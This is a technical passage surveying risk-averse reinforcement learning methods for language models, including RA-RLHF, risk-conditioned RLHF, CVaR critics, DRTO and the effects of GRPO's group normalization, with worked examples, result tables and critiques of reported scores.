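RA-RLHF starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. Each iteration then has four steps:

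1. The policy writes one response to each of B prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The trainer keeps the B₀ responses with the lowest scores.
3. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the token rewards of the kept responses, computes advantages with the critic, and updates the policy and the critic.
4. A controller compares the KL divergence of the kept responses with a target, raising β if the divergence is too high and lowering it if it is too low.

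B₀ starts at B, stays there for a warm-up period, then falls at a constant rate to αB, rounded up. On a task built from IMDB movie reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues used B = 128 and α = 0.4. They kept all 128 responses for the first 30 of 194 iterations, then reduced the number kept by about one every two iterations until it reached 52 at iteration 185. The policy therefore trained at the target α for only the last ten iterations, and the whole run used about 73% of the generated responses. On Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, α was 0.2 and B₀ was at its final value of 26 for the last 15 of 288 iterations.

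The schedule adapts a method from Greenberg and colleagues, who introduced lowering α gradually for tasks where early failures fill the whole tail. Here the failures are hostile continuations of hostile openings, which are common early in training. Fine-tuning on positive text beforehand has the same purpose.

A comparison of four schedules provides limited evidence about this. Starting to drop responses after one iteration instead of 30 raised the average reward on IMDB from 1.57 to 1.62. But none of the schedules starts at the target α, so the comparison does not show what would happen without a gradual reduction.

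### How the update differs from the CVaR gradient

The CVaR gradient weights each response in the tail in proportion to its distance below the threshold η. Chaudhary and colleagues present this gradient but train with a different update. They keep only the responses in the tail and weight them by PPO's usual advantages, which compare each response with the critic's prediction.

Suppose all B responses answer the prompt from the four-response example, with α = 0.25. The kept responses are harmful replies (reward −3) and useless ones (reward 0), and once the critic has fitted them, it predicts their average, −1.2. The harmful reply gets an advantage of −1.8 and the useless reply +1.2. The trainer never keeps the decent and excellent replies, so they contribute nothing to the update, which favors the useless reply over both. CVaR weights would penalize the harmful reply and treat the other three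 alike.

RA-RLHF pools its batch across prompts, which changes the result. Suppose half the prompts are the running example and half are easier versions with rewards 6 points higher. At α = 0.5, the trainer keeps every response to the harder prompts and none to the easier ones, so training is equivalent to risk-neutral PPO on the harder prompts alone. The critic predicts the ordinary mean of 0.30 for those prompts, and the excellent reply gets a positive advantage.

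A real batch falls between these cases because its tail contains both typical responses to hard prompts and unusually bad responses to moderately hard ones. As the prompts vary more in difficulty, RA-RLHF becomes more like a curriculum of hard prompts and less like risk aversion over responses.

The selection also affects the KL controller. Low-scoring responses to a given prompt tend to be ones that training has made less likely, so their log-ratios understate the policy's divergence. At the ordinary optimum of the running example with β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.34, but the average log-ratio over the worst quarter of responses is −0.56. A controller that used this estimate would lower β even though the policy had already moved away from the reference model. This error could do little harm in the published runs, because their settings limit each change in β to about 0.26%. In the IMDB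 run, β started at 0.2 and had to stay between 0.12 and 0.33.

### Results on small models

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model generated up to 48 tokens to continue IMDB reviews, and up to 32 to continue Jigsaw comments and passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Rewards came from public classifiers, which gave higher scores to more positive or less toxic text. The table shows average scores on the worst prompts, with standard deviations over three seeds in parentheses. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters.

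| Task | Before training | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-2 | −2.607 | −1.161 (0.366) | −0.44 (0.514) |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 0.348 | 1.693 (0.027) | 2.057 (0.058) |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.662 | 2.561 (0.077) | 2.834 (0.053) |
| IMDB, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

RA-RLHF did better on every task. Its largest gain, on IMDB, is also the noisiest, at about two standard errors, compared with about ten on Jigsaw and five on RealToxicityPrompts. The GPT-J comparison comes from a single seed, and the run reached a 24-hour limit after covering only 70% of the training data. Memory limits also forced a batch size of 8 and the use of a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy.

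These scores measure prompt-level risk. Chaudhary and colleagues defined the IMDB tail as prompts whose own text scored −2.5 or lower, then averaged the scores of the responses to those prompts. A policy could do well on this measure and still occasionally give a terrible response to an ordinary prompt.

Perplexity on IMDB rose from 44.32 to 47.39. It measures how improbable a fixed set of positive reviews is under the model, so it indicates how far the model has drifted from such text but does not directly test whether the model's output is coherent. The number of distinct words and phrases in the output barely changed, and the responses were about as long as under RLHF or longer.

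Average reward also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24 with GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 in a single-seed run on RealToxicityPrompts. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 on IMDB raised average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.34 to 48.61. As in the four-response example, the higher average may come from moving further from the reference policy, but these policies may also have learned more from hard prompts. Adding two baselines, ordinary PPO at the same KL divergence and ordinary PPO with hard prompts oversampled, would help separate these explanations. The oversampling baseline matters especially on Jigsaw, where toxic comments made up 30% of the training set but half of the test set.

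### A policy that takes α as an input

An RA-RLHF model has one level of risk aversion, so a developer who wants several levels has to train several models. In risk-conditioned RLHF, Liu and colleagues instead train one policy that receives α along with the prompt. They freeze the base model and add five sets of small corrections to its attention layers. A gating network turns α into five weights that sum to one, and the model applies the weighted mixture of corrections. For Pythia-70M, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

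Each iteration draws 8 prompts and gives each one an α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy writes 32 responses per prompt, which allows the trainer to measure the tail within a prompt. A small threshold network takes the average of the prompt's token embeddings together with α and outputs η. Each response then gets the weight

η − (η − r_KL)₊/α − (β/α) 1{r_KL ≤ η},

where r_KL is again the KL-penalized reward. PPO uses these weights to update the policy.

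The last term comes from putting the KL penalty inside the CVaR. With their β of 0.05, this term subtracts 0.5 from the weight of every tail response at α = 0.1 and 0.056 at α = 0.9.

They tested the policy at four values of α not used in training. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α, which measures response-level CVaR. The table gives the results for Pythia-70M on Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts where a separate model scores how harmful the responses are. Higher scores mean safer responses, and standard deviations over five seeds are about 0.2 for the trained models.

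| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned, one model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single conditioned model nearly matches four separate ones, but so does the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.1, which is within 0.1 of the best score in every column. On this task, a developer could train one cautious model and not need to adjust α later. The results on RealToxicityPrompts are similar. The trade-off is clear only on IMDB, where the model trained at α = 0.1 scores 0.66 at the 0.2 level and 0.79 at the 0.8 level, compared with 0.29 and 0.89 for the model trained at α = 0.9.

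Liu and colleagues also compared their model with the best of five RA-RLHF models trained at the values of α in their training set. Across the three tasks and four levels, the conditioned model was ahead in seven comparisons, tied in three and behind in two, always by less than one standard deviation. They also used another language model to judge safety. By that measure, the conditioned model won 10 of 12 comparisons with the best-of-five baseline but lost 11 of 12 with the separately trained models. The margins in these safety comparisons were mostly a few percentage points.

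Simpler ways to control α did worse. Describing the desired risk level in the prompt, without any training, scored 0.98 at α = 0.2. Averaging the output logits of the two RA-RLHF models trained at the nearest values of α scored 7.20, compared with 8.54 for the conditioned model. Averaging rarely produces a response that is unlikely under both models. If a balanced answer has a probability of 1% under each model, and one model nearly always refuses while the other nearly always complies, averaging their logits equally raises that probability to only about 5%.

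A theorem bounds the error at values of α between those used in training, but the bound is too loose to be informative for this experiment. It includes a term of at least 2h/α_min times the reward range, where h is the spacing between the training values and α_min is the smallest of them. Here h = 0.2 and α_min = 0.1, so this term alone is at least four times the reward range.

### Inconsistencies in the reported scores

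Some of the scores cannot all be CVaRs of the same policy. The reward on IMDB is a probability, so no response can score above 1. Liu and colleagues give the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.9 a CVaR of 0.69 at level 0.6 and 0.89 at level 0.8. For both to hold, the fifth of responses between those levels would have to average

(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49.

Several other rows fail the same kind of check. In the row for the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.3 on Safe-RLHF, for example, one group of responses would have to score higher on average than the group ranked above it. The evaluations may have differed between levels in a way the paper doesn't describe. Until someone explains or reproduces the figures, the apparent benefit of training at a particular α is uncertain.

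For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues again conclude that the conditioned model performs comparably to separately trained RA-RLHF models, but the baseline scores are almost the same as those for Pythia-70M. The untrained Llama model scores −2.70, −2.53, −2.48 and −2.26 at the four levels, which is 0.12 or 0.13 above Pythia. The prompted model shows the same shift, and at level 0.2 the five RA-RLHF models score 8.59, 7.12, 5.86, 5.58 and 5.68, each exactly 0.11 above its Pythia counterpart. Such a nearly constant difference is hard to explain, because the Llama model has more than a hundred times as many parameters and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions safely. The Llama results therefore add little independent support until another group repeats them. Results for Pythia-2.8B follow the same general pattern as those for Pythia-70M.

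The evaluation also measures the tail within each prompt. Risk-conditioned RLHF optimizes this tail, but RA-RLHF does not because it pools the batch. A lower score for RA-RLHF on this measure would therefore not show that it is worse at its own objective.

### What the critic should predict

PPO normally trains its critic to predict the mean remaining reward. That critic can still serve as a baseline if training keeps every response and replaces the reward r with η − (η − r)₊/α. Its prediction depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This argument doesn't hold for RA-RLHF, which selects responses by their outcomes.

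A mean-value critic is valid but doesn't predict the tail. In the running example with η = 0, the transformed reward is −12 for the harmful reply and 0 for the other three, with an average of −1.2. The mean critic predicts 0.30, so the advantages are −12.3 for the harmful reply and −0.3 for the others. If a batch contains no harmful reply, the update pushes down every response in it. A critic fitted to the transformed reward would give advantages of −10.8 and 1.2, so the same batch would push all its responses up.

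The problem is more serious when the critic also assigns credit to individual tokens. PPO implementations usually do this with generalized advantage estimation, which replaces part of the actual outcome with the critic's predictions at later tokens. A decay factor controls how much is replaced. At a factor of 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the critic serves only as a baseline. At 0.95, a common setting, the final reward has a weight of only 0.09 in the first token's advantage for a 48-token response, and most of the signal comes from the critic.

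Suppose the first token commits the policy to one of two equally likely kinds of answer. A bold answer gets a reward of 2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, while a cautious one always gets 0.8. The mean critic assigns them values of 1.0 and 0.8, which gives the bold opening an advantage of 0.1. At α = 0.25 the threshold is η = 0.8, and the transformed rewards average −2.24 for the bold answer and 0.8 for the cautious one. A critic trained on the transformed reward would give the bold opening an advantage of −1.52. If the decay factor is low, the mean critic can therefore train the first token in the wrong direction, even though the final reward is risk-averse.

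The transformation has to apply to the response's total reward because η is a threshold on that total. Transforming each token's KL penalty separately would optimize a different objective. The critic's targets change whenever η does. RA-RLHF implicitly changes its critic's targets as B₀ shrinks. PPO usually limits how far a value prediction can move in one update, which slows the critic's adjustment.

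A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of the remaining reward instead of its mean, and a trainer can compute CVaR at any α from them. Liu and colleagues trace this approach to implicit quantile networks, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, and to later work on robot navigation with adjustable risk aversion. Neither RA-RLHF nor risk-conditioned RLHF uses such a critic for text. The threshold network is similar but more limited. It predicts one quantile from the prompt and α, so its estimate cannot reflect changes in risk partway through a response.

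### Advantage scaling and clipping

Many PPO implementations, including RA-RLHF's, also whiten the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This can remove information about how severe a rare failure was. In the earlier batch of eight, CVaR at α = 0.25 gives a weight of −6.4 to the worst response and 0 to the other seven. Whitening turns these into −2.65 and 0.38. If the worst response had scored −240 instead of −2.4, the whitened weights would be the same. When the trainer whitens only the selected tail, as in RA-RLHF, subtracting the mean also introduces a bias, because the average leaves out the responses above the cutoff.

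At the usual setting, clipping stops rewarding decreases in a token's probability once it has fallen by 20%, regardless of the advantage's size. A token with an advantage of −12 will reach this limit in fewer gradient steps than one with −1.2, but both may end near it after several passes over the batch. The limit applies to each token separately, so a 48-token response could still become about 45,000 times less likely if every token's probability fell by 20%.

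PPO does not cap the loss if a token with a negative advantage becomes more likely. This can happen when training on other responses changes shared parameters. CVaR makes the gradient larger in this case because it multiplies the shortfall by 1/α. Liu and colleagues use a clipping range of 0.05 instead of 0.2 and cap the gradient norm at 0.1. These settings should make training more stable, but may also slow the correction of severe failures.

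### Constraining the tail instead of maximizing it

One form of constrained RLHF maximizes average helpfulness while limiting average harmfulness. Chaudhary and colleagues object that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the harmfulness average. For example, a policy whose safety score is 1 for 90% of its responses and −5 for the rest has an average score of 0.4. It satisfies a requirement that the average be at least 0, although its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −5.

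A CVaR constraint would require the average safety score of the worst responses to stay above a limit. In PPO, this would mean subtracting (ν/α)(η − s)₊ from the helpfulness reward, where s is the safety score and ν is a multiplier that rises when the policy violates the constraint. Unlike the RA-RLHF objective, the resulting reward still distinguishes between two safe responses of different quality, but it has the critic problems described above and needs a separate safety score. Neither RA-RLHF nor risk-conditioned RLHF tests such a constraint, so their results don't show how it would perform on language models.

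### Exponential weights on parts of a response

The tail methods above give one risk weight to a whole response. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, give different weights to different parts of it. Their method, DRTO, starts from a version of PPO that adds token-level rewards taken from a DPO-trained model. They cut each response into as many as eight spans, placing cuts at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, and average PPO's token losses within each span. In one variant, span i then gets a weight proportional to

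exp(κL_i),

where L_i is its loss and κ is positive. Spans with negative advantages have high losses, so they count for more in the update.

These are the worst-case weights: they give the highest average loss of any reweighting of the spans that stays within a chosen KL divergence from the original weights. That KL limit determines κ. The same duality underlies exponential utility, but here it applies to PPO losses rather than rewards, and the spread it penalizes combines variation across prompts, responses and positions within a response.

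The method only approximately matches a risk-averse reward objective. Before the first gradient step on a batch, a span's loss is −A, where A is its average advantage. Its contribution to the update is therefore proportional to A exp(−κA), or about A − κA² for small κ. If A measures the reward's distance from its mean, exponential utility at λ = −2κ gives the same expression up to a constant. The two differ for large κ, because A exp(−κA) falls once A exceeds 1/κ. The method then reinforces the best spans less than moderately good ones.

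Jin and colleagues set the radius at 0.01, which makes the reweighting mild. If the losses are roughly normal, a span whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 14% more weight than in ordinary training. Their other variant minimizes the mean loss plus 0.32 standard deviations, which gives the same span 32% more weight. The second variant is therefore more risk-averse, and differences in the two variants' results may be due to the degree of risk aversion as much as to the formula.

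They trained Llama3-8B on mathematics and Qwen3-8B on code, with one seed per configuration. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. RTO is the version of PPO they built the method on.

| Benchmark | PPO | RTO | DRTO, exponential | DRTO, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.2 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 17.0 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
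| GPQA (graduate science) | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 84.15 | 87.80 | 85.37 | 88.41 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.84 | 37.84 | 40.54 | 39.96 |

The exponential variant's gain on MATH-500 is four questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Its score on LiveCodeBench equals that of supervised fine-tuning alone, so its gain over RTO there may only recover a loss that RTO caused. Cutting responses into spans made little difference to this variant. With one weight per response, it scored 76.8 on GSM8K, 18.6 on MATH-500 and 26.3 on GPQA. When the training and test problems both came from GSM8K, it scored 80.1 and RTO scored 80.2.

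Jin and colleagues designed these tests to measure accuracy on problems that differ from the training data. They do not report the worst responses to a prompt or the CVaR of any reward. The experiments therefore suggest that DRTO may improve average accuracy on such problems, but do not show that it makes bad outcomes rarer.

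## What GRPO's group normalization does to reward spread

GRPO's advantage for a response is its reward minus the group mean m, divided by the group's standard deviation s. Subtracting m makes the advantages sum to zero, and dividing by s gives them a standard deviation of 1, however much the rewards vary. The advantages therefore stay the same if the trainer adds a constant to every reward for a prompt or multiplies them all by a positive factor. For example, rewards of 20, 50, 60 and 70 give the same advantages as the running example's −3, 0, 1 and 2.

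### What the invariance cancels and what it inflates

GRPO's group normalization cancels any uncertainty penalty that applies equally to the whole group. If a reward model is unreliable on medical questions, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every response to those questions doesn't change the advantages, and neither does halving the rewards. To give a whole prompt less influence, the trainer has to scale down that prompt's advantages after normalization.

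When only two rewards are possible, group normalization removes any effect of the gap between them, because any two values can be shifted and rescaled to 0 and 1. Scoring wrong answers −10 instead of 0 therefore leaves every advantage unchanged. The penalty can matter only if there is a third outcome, such as declining to answer. Normalizing the exponential-utility weights of 0/1 rewards likewise gives ordinary GRPO at every λ, so a risk-sensitive weight has to be applied after the normalization or replace it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* reports this problem for its own method, which multiplies binary rewards by a factor that depends on the prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor, but subtracting only the mean preserves it.

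Dividing by the group's standard deviation s also inflates tiny differences. If seven responses score 0.900 and one scores 0.899, the lower one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. When a group's responses are equally good and a reward model's scores differ only through noise, GRPO scales that noise up to the size of a real difference and trains on it. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to s, as in the formula analyzed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025). With ε = 0.001, the −2.65 would shrink to −0.66, but ε has little effect when s is much larger than ε.

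Near-ties become common when the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing. The KL-penalized rewards for a prompt converge as the policy approaches the ordinary optimum, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales their differences back up, so the updates do not shrink as they should. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* adds that, for 0/1 rewards, subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalization changes the objective.

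### The bound on severity

If seven responses in a group of eight have the same reward and one scores lower by d, the mean is d/8 below the common reward and the standard deviation is d√7/8. The low-scoring response gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the others gets 1/√7, or about 0.38. The shortfall d cancels, so the advantages don't reflect how much worse that response was. The same information is lost when PPO whitens its advantages.

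In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value. If one response has advantage A, the others must sum to −A, so their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1). The squares of all G advantages add up to G, which gives the bound. The bound is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.94 for a group of 64. A single extreme low score also hides smaller failures. If six responses score 1, one scores 0.9 and one scores −1,000, the response that scored 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.378, almost the same as the six that scored 1.

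Because group normalization limits how negative an advantage can be, GRPO can favor an answer with a much lower mean reward. Suppose a policy gives a cautious answer half the time, which always scores 0.8, and a bold answer the other half. The bold answer scores 2 with probability 0.8 and −300 with probability 0.2, so its mean is −58.4. With groups of eight, its average advantage is still about +0.17, so GRPO makes it more likely. In 43% of groups no bold answer fails, and in almost all of these the bold answers get positive advantages and the cautious ones negative. When a bold answer does fail, its advantage cannot go below −2.65. Even if a failure scored minus one million, the bold answer's average advantage would stay above 0.16. With groups of 64, that average is about −0.3, and training favors the cautious answer.

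Groups of two are the extreme case, because the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. *GradAlign* (2026) uses this to construct an example in which the normalized update points in a different direction from the gradient of mean reward. In the running four-response example, groups of two give average advantages under the reference policy of −0.9 for the harmful reply, −0.4 for the useless one, 0.4 for the decent one and 0.9 for the excellent one. Each average advantage is the probability that the reply beats another sample from the policy minus the probability that it loses. Mean-reward training would use −3.3, −0.3, 0.7 and 1.7, so it would penalize the harmful reply 11 times as strongly as the useless one, compared with about twice as strongly under group normalization.

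### The arcsine objective for 0/1 rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, the sample mean and standard deviation match these values. The average update for the prompt is then

E[(r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π] = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).

GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p). It therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, whereas ordinary training maximizes the average of p.

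Finite groups give smaller weights. The last two columns come from averaging the GRPO update over the possible numbers of correct answers in a group.

| p | 2 arcsin(√p) | Weight, very large groups | Weight, G = 64 | Weight, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

According to the formula, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time gets five times the weight of one it solves half the time, but with groups of eight it gets only 1.4 times the weight. As p approaches 0, the formula grows without limit, but the actual weight approaches √(G − 1) because a group with any success almost always has exactly one, and that response's advantage can't exceed √(G − 1). The weights are symmetric around p = 0.5, so prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.99 get the same extra weight as those with rates of 0.1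 and 0.01.

### The exact update, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for a finite group. If k of the G answers are correct, each correct answer has advantage √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). Averaging advantage times ∇log π over the group gives

update = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

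Here s̄₊ is the average of ∇log π over the correct answers, s̄₋ is the average over the wrong ones, and σ is the group's reward standard deviation. The identity holds for any policy but covers only 0/1 rewards and the first gradient step on a batch, before clipping has any effect. The length of the update depends on both σ and how far apart s̄₊ and s̄₋ are, although Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length.

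They use the identity to compare GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its update is σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋), which in expectation follows the gradient of p. (It also separately removes a normalization by response length.) In a group of eight, one correct answer gives σ = 0.33 and four give σ = 0.5. The multiplier for a group with one correct answer is therefore 66% of the multiplier for an evenly split group under GRPO, which uses σ, and 44% under Dr. GRPO, which uses σ².

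The other variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In GRPO, only the KL penalty acts on these groups. They occur with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of a correct answer and G is the group size, or 66% of the time at p = 0.05 and G = 8. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on problems it could not solve. Reward and policy loss both stayed at zero, while the KL term caused the shortest responses to collapse in length.

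The weights depend on how DAPO replaces groups whose answers all receive the same reward. Using groups from new prompts leaves the relative weights unchanged, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. Resampling the same prompt until its answers receive different rewards gives hard prompts much more influence. With groups of eight, this raises the weight at p = 0.01 from 2.6 to 34, about 18 times the weight at p = 0.5.

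Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset, with 64 attempts at each. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be silent, with all attempts right or all wrong. For very large groups, prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so most of the difficulty reweighting that the arcsine formula predicts disappears.

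### Whether GRPO is risk-sensitive

Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, it can look like a risk-adjusted objective. But to penalize spread, an update has to include the gradient of s. Maximizing the mean minus c standard deviations, for example, adds −c∇s to the gradient of the mean. Maximizing the ratio of mean to standard deviation gives

∇m/s − (m/s²)∇s.

GRPO treats s as a constant, so its gradient has only the ∇m/s term. In a very large group, its update for a single prompt therefore points in the same direction as ordinary mean-reward training, but with a different step size.

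The step size matters when there is a KL penalty, because dividing the reward gradient by s has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by s. The two forces balance at

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/(βs)),

where s is the standard deviation of reward under π itself. In the four-response example with β = 1, one solution has s = 0.65. It gives the excellent reply 49% of the time and the harmful one 0.02%, compared with 33% and 0.2% without the division. This result matches ordinary training at β = 0.65 and involves no aversion to bad outcomes. As training reduces the spread, it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If β is below about 0.8 in this example, the two never balance and the policy moves toward giving the excellent reply every time. Finite groups stop short of that point because a nearly uniform policy produces mostly silent groups.

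With three or more reward values, the large-group update is not the gradient of any objective. The update is ∇m/s, where m is the mean reward and s is the standard deviation. An objective whose gradient always points along ∇m can depend only on m, so its slope with respect to m would have to be 1/s. But policies with the same mean can have different standard deviations. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, probabilities of (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) and (0.32, 0.36, 0.32) both give a mean of 1, but the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.8. The objective would therefore need a slope of both 5 and 1.25 at m = 1. This conflict cannot arise with 0/1 rewards, because the mean determines the standard deviation.

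A different problem arises when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as with a bonus for differing from them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean is then enough to change the objective. Such a bonus keeps none of its intended weight in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight. For some rewards that depend on the group, the expected update is again not the gradient of any objective, even without dividing by the standard deviation.

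The arcsine objective depends on how success rates are spread across prompts, because it is concave for p below 0.5 and convex above it. Two prompts with success rates of 0.01 and 0.49 average 0.25, but their total value is the same as that of two prompts at 0.18. Success rates of 0.51 and 0.99 average 0.75, but their total value is the same as that of two prompts at 0.82. GRPO therefore penalizes uneven performance among hard prompts and rewards it among easy ones, a combination that a designer who wanted risk aversion would probably not choose.

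### Where GRPO sits on a scale of risk preference

*CurveRL* describes ordinary policy-gradient training (REINFORCE), GRPO and a method called MaxRL as points on a continuum of risk preference. MaxRL, which Tajwar and colleagues introduced in 2026, aims to maximize the average of log p over prompts, so its weight is 1/p. The scale comes from applying exponential utility with positive λ to the responses for each prompt and averaging over prompts. For 0/1 rewards, the value of a prompt is (1/λ) log(1 + p(exp(λ) − 1)), and its weight is

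(exp(λ) − 1)/(λ(1 + p(exp(λ) − 1))).

As λ approaches 0, this weight approaches 1, the weight REINFORCE uses. As λ grows, λ times the weight approaches 1/p, the weight MaxRL uses. The table shows each method's weight relative to its own weight at p = 0.5, assuming very large groups.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
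| Exponential utility, λ = 2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MaxRL | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

GRPO does not lie on this scale because no single λ can reproduce its weight. As p rises, the exponential-utility weight falls for any positive λ and rises for any negative λ, while GRPO's weight falls and then rises. The proof in *CurveRL* connects only REINFORCE and MaxRL.

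Whether an objective is called risk-seeking or risk-averse depends on whether one considers spread across responses to a prompt or spread across prompts. *CurveRL* calls an emphasis on hard prompts risk-seeking, because exponential utility with positive λ gives weight to the chance that one response succeeds. The same objective is risk-averse across prompts. MaxRL scores success rates of 0.01 and 0.49 on two prompts the same as 0.07 on both, their geometric mean, so it discourages leaving some prompts unsolved while improving others.

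The scale is also limited to 0/1 rewards, where p determines the whole distribution of rewards for a prompt, so it cannot show how a method weighs a mild failure against a severe one. If the policy could solve every prompt perfectly, REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL would all have the same optimum. Their weights matter because training is finite and improving the policy on one prompt can make it worse on another.

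*CurveRL* also proposes weighting each prompt by how its success rate, p, compares with those of other recent prompts. The weight is f/F, where F is the share of recent prompts with success rates at or below p, and f is the density of success rates at p. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this weight equals MaxRL's 1/p. *CurveRL* reports experiments on two Qwen3 base models, trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. The table gives average percentages on five benchmarks, where pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct.

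| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

On the smaller model, GRPO raised single-answer accuracy but slightly lowered pass@64. The methods that emphasize hard prompts improved both, and their advantage over GRPO was much larger in pass@64. This fits the mathematics of MaxRL, because the gradient of log p is the sum over k of each pass@k gradient divided by k. The comparison does not isolate the effect of GRPO's division, because MaxRL and CurveRL replace it with other weights instead of removing it.

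### Bias in the estimated advantages

Small groups also give biased estimates of how good a response is relative to the policy's true average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 0/1 rewards with the group mean subtracted but no division, and considers only groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In these groups, the average advantage is too low on hard prompts (true success rate p < 0.5) and too high on easy ones. At p = 0.05 with groups of eight, the average success rate in these mixed groups is 0.15, and a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of its true 0.95. At p = 0.95, a wrong answer gets −0.83 on average instead of −0.95.

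The word "biased" can mislead here, because Yang and colleagues note that the error averages to zero over all groups. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, point out that including a response's own reward in the group mean multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G. For groups of eight, this factor is 0.875, and 0.95 × 0.875 gives the 0.83 above. It is the same for every prompt, so a larger learning rate can compensate for it. Without the division, the expected update does not favor easy prompts when silent groups count as zeros. The bias in mixed groups matters more when a trainer keeps resampling a prompt until its group is mixed.

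Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. Yang and colleagues prove that a correct answer's normalized advantage is still too low on average when p is below 1/G. At p = 0.05, it averages 2.35 in groups of eight, compared with 4.36 in a very large group. The bound of 2.65 limits both the credit for a rare success and the penalty for a rare failure.

The proposed remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy and compares each group's success rate with it. In groups below the estimate, it increases the advantages of correct answers and shrinks those of wrong ones. In groups above the estimate, it does the reverse. For example, if the estimate is 0.6 and one answer in eight is correct, HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by exp(0.475) = 1.61 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.62, apart from a constant scale factor. Adding HA-DW to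 GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

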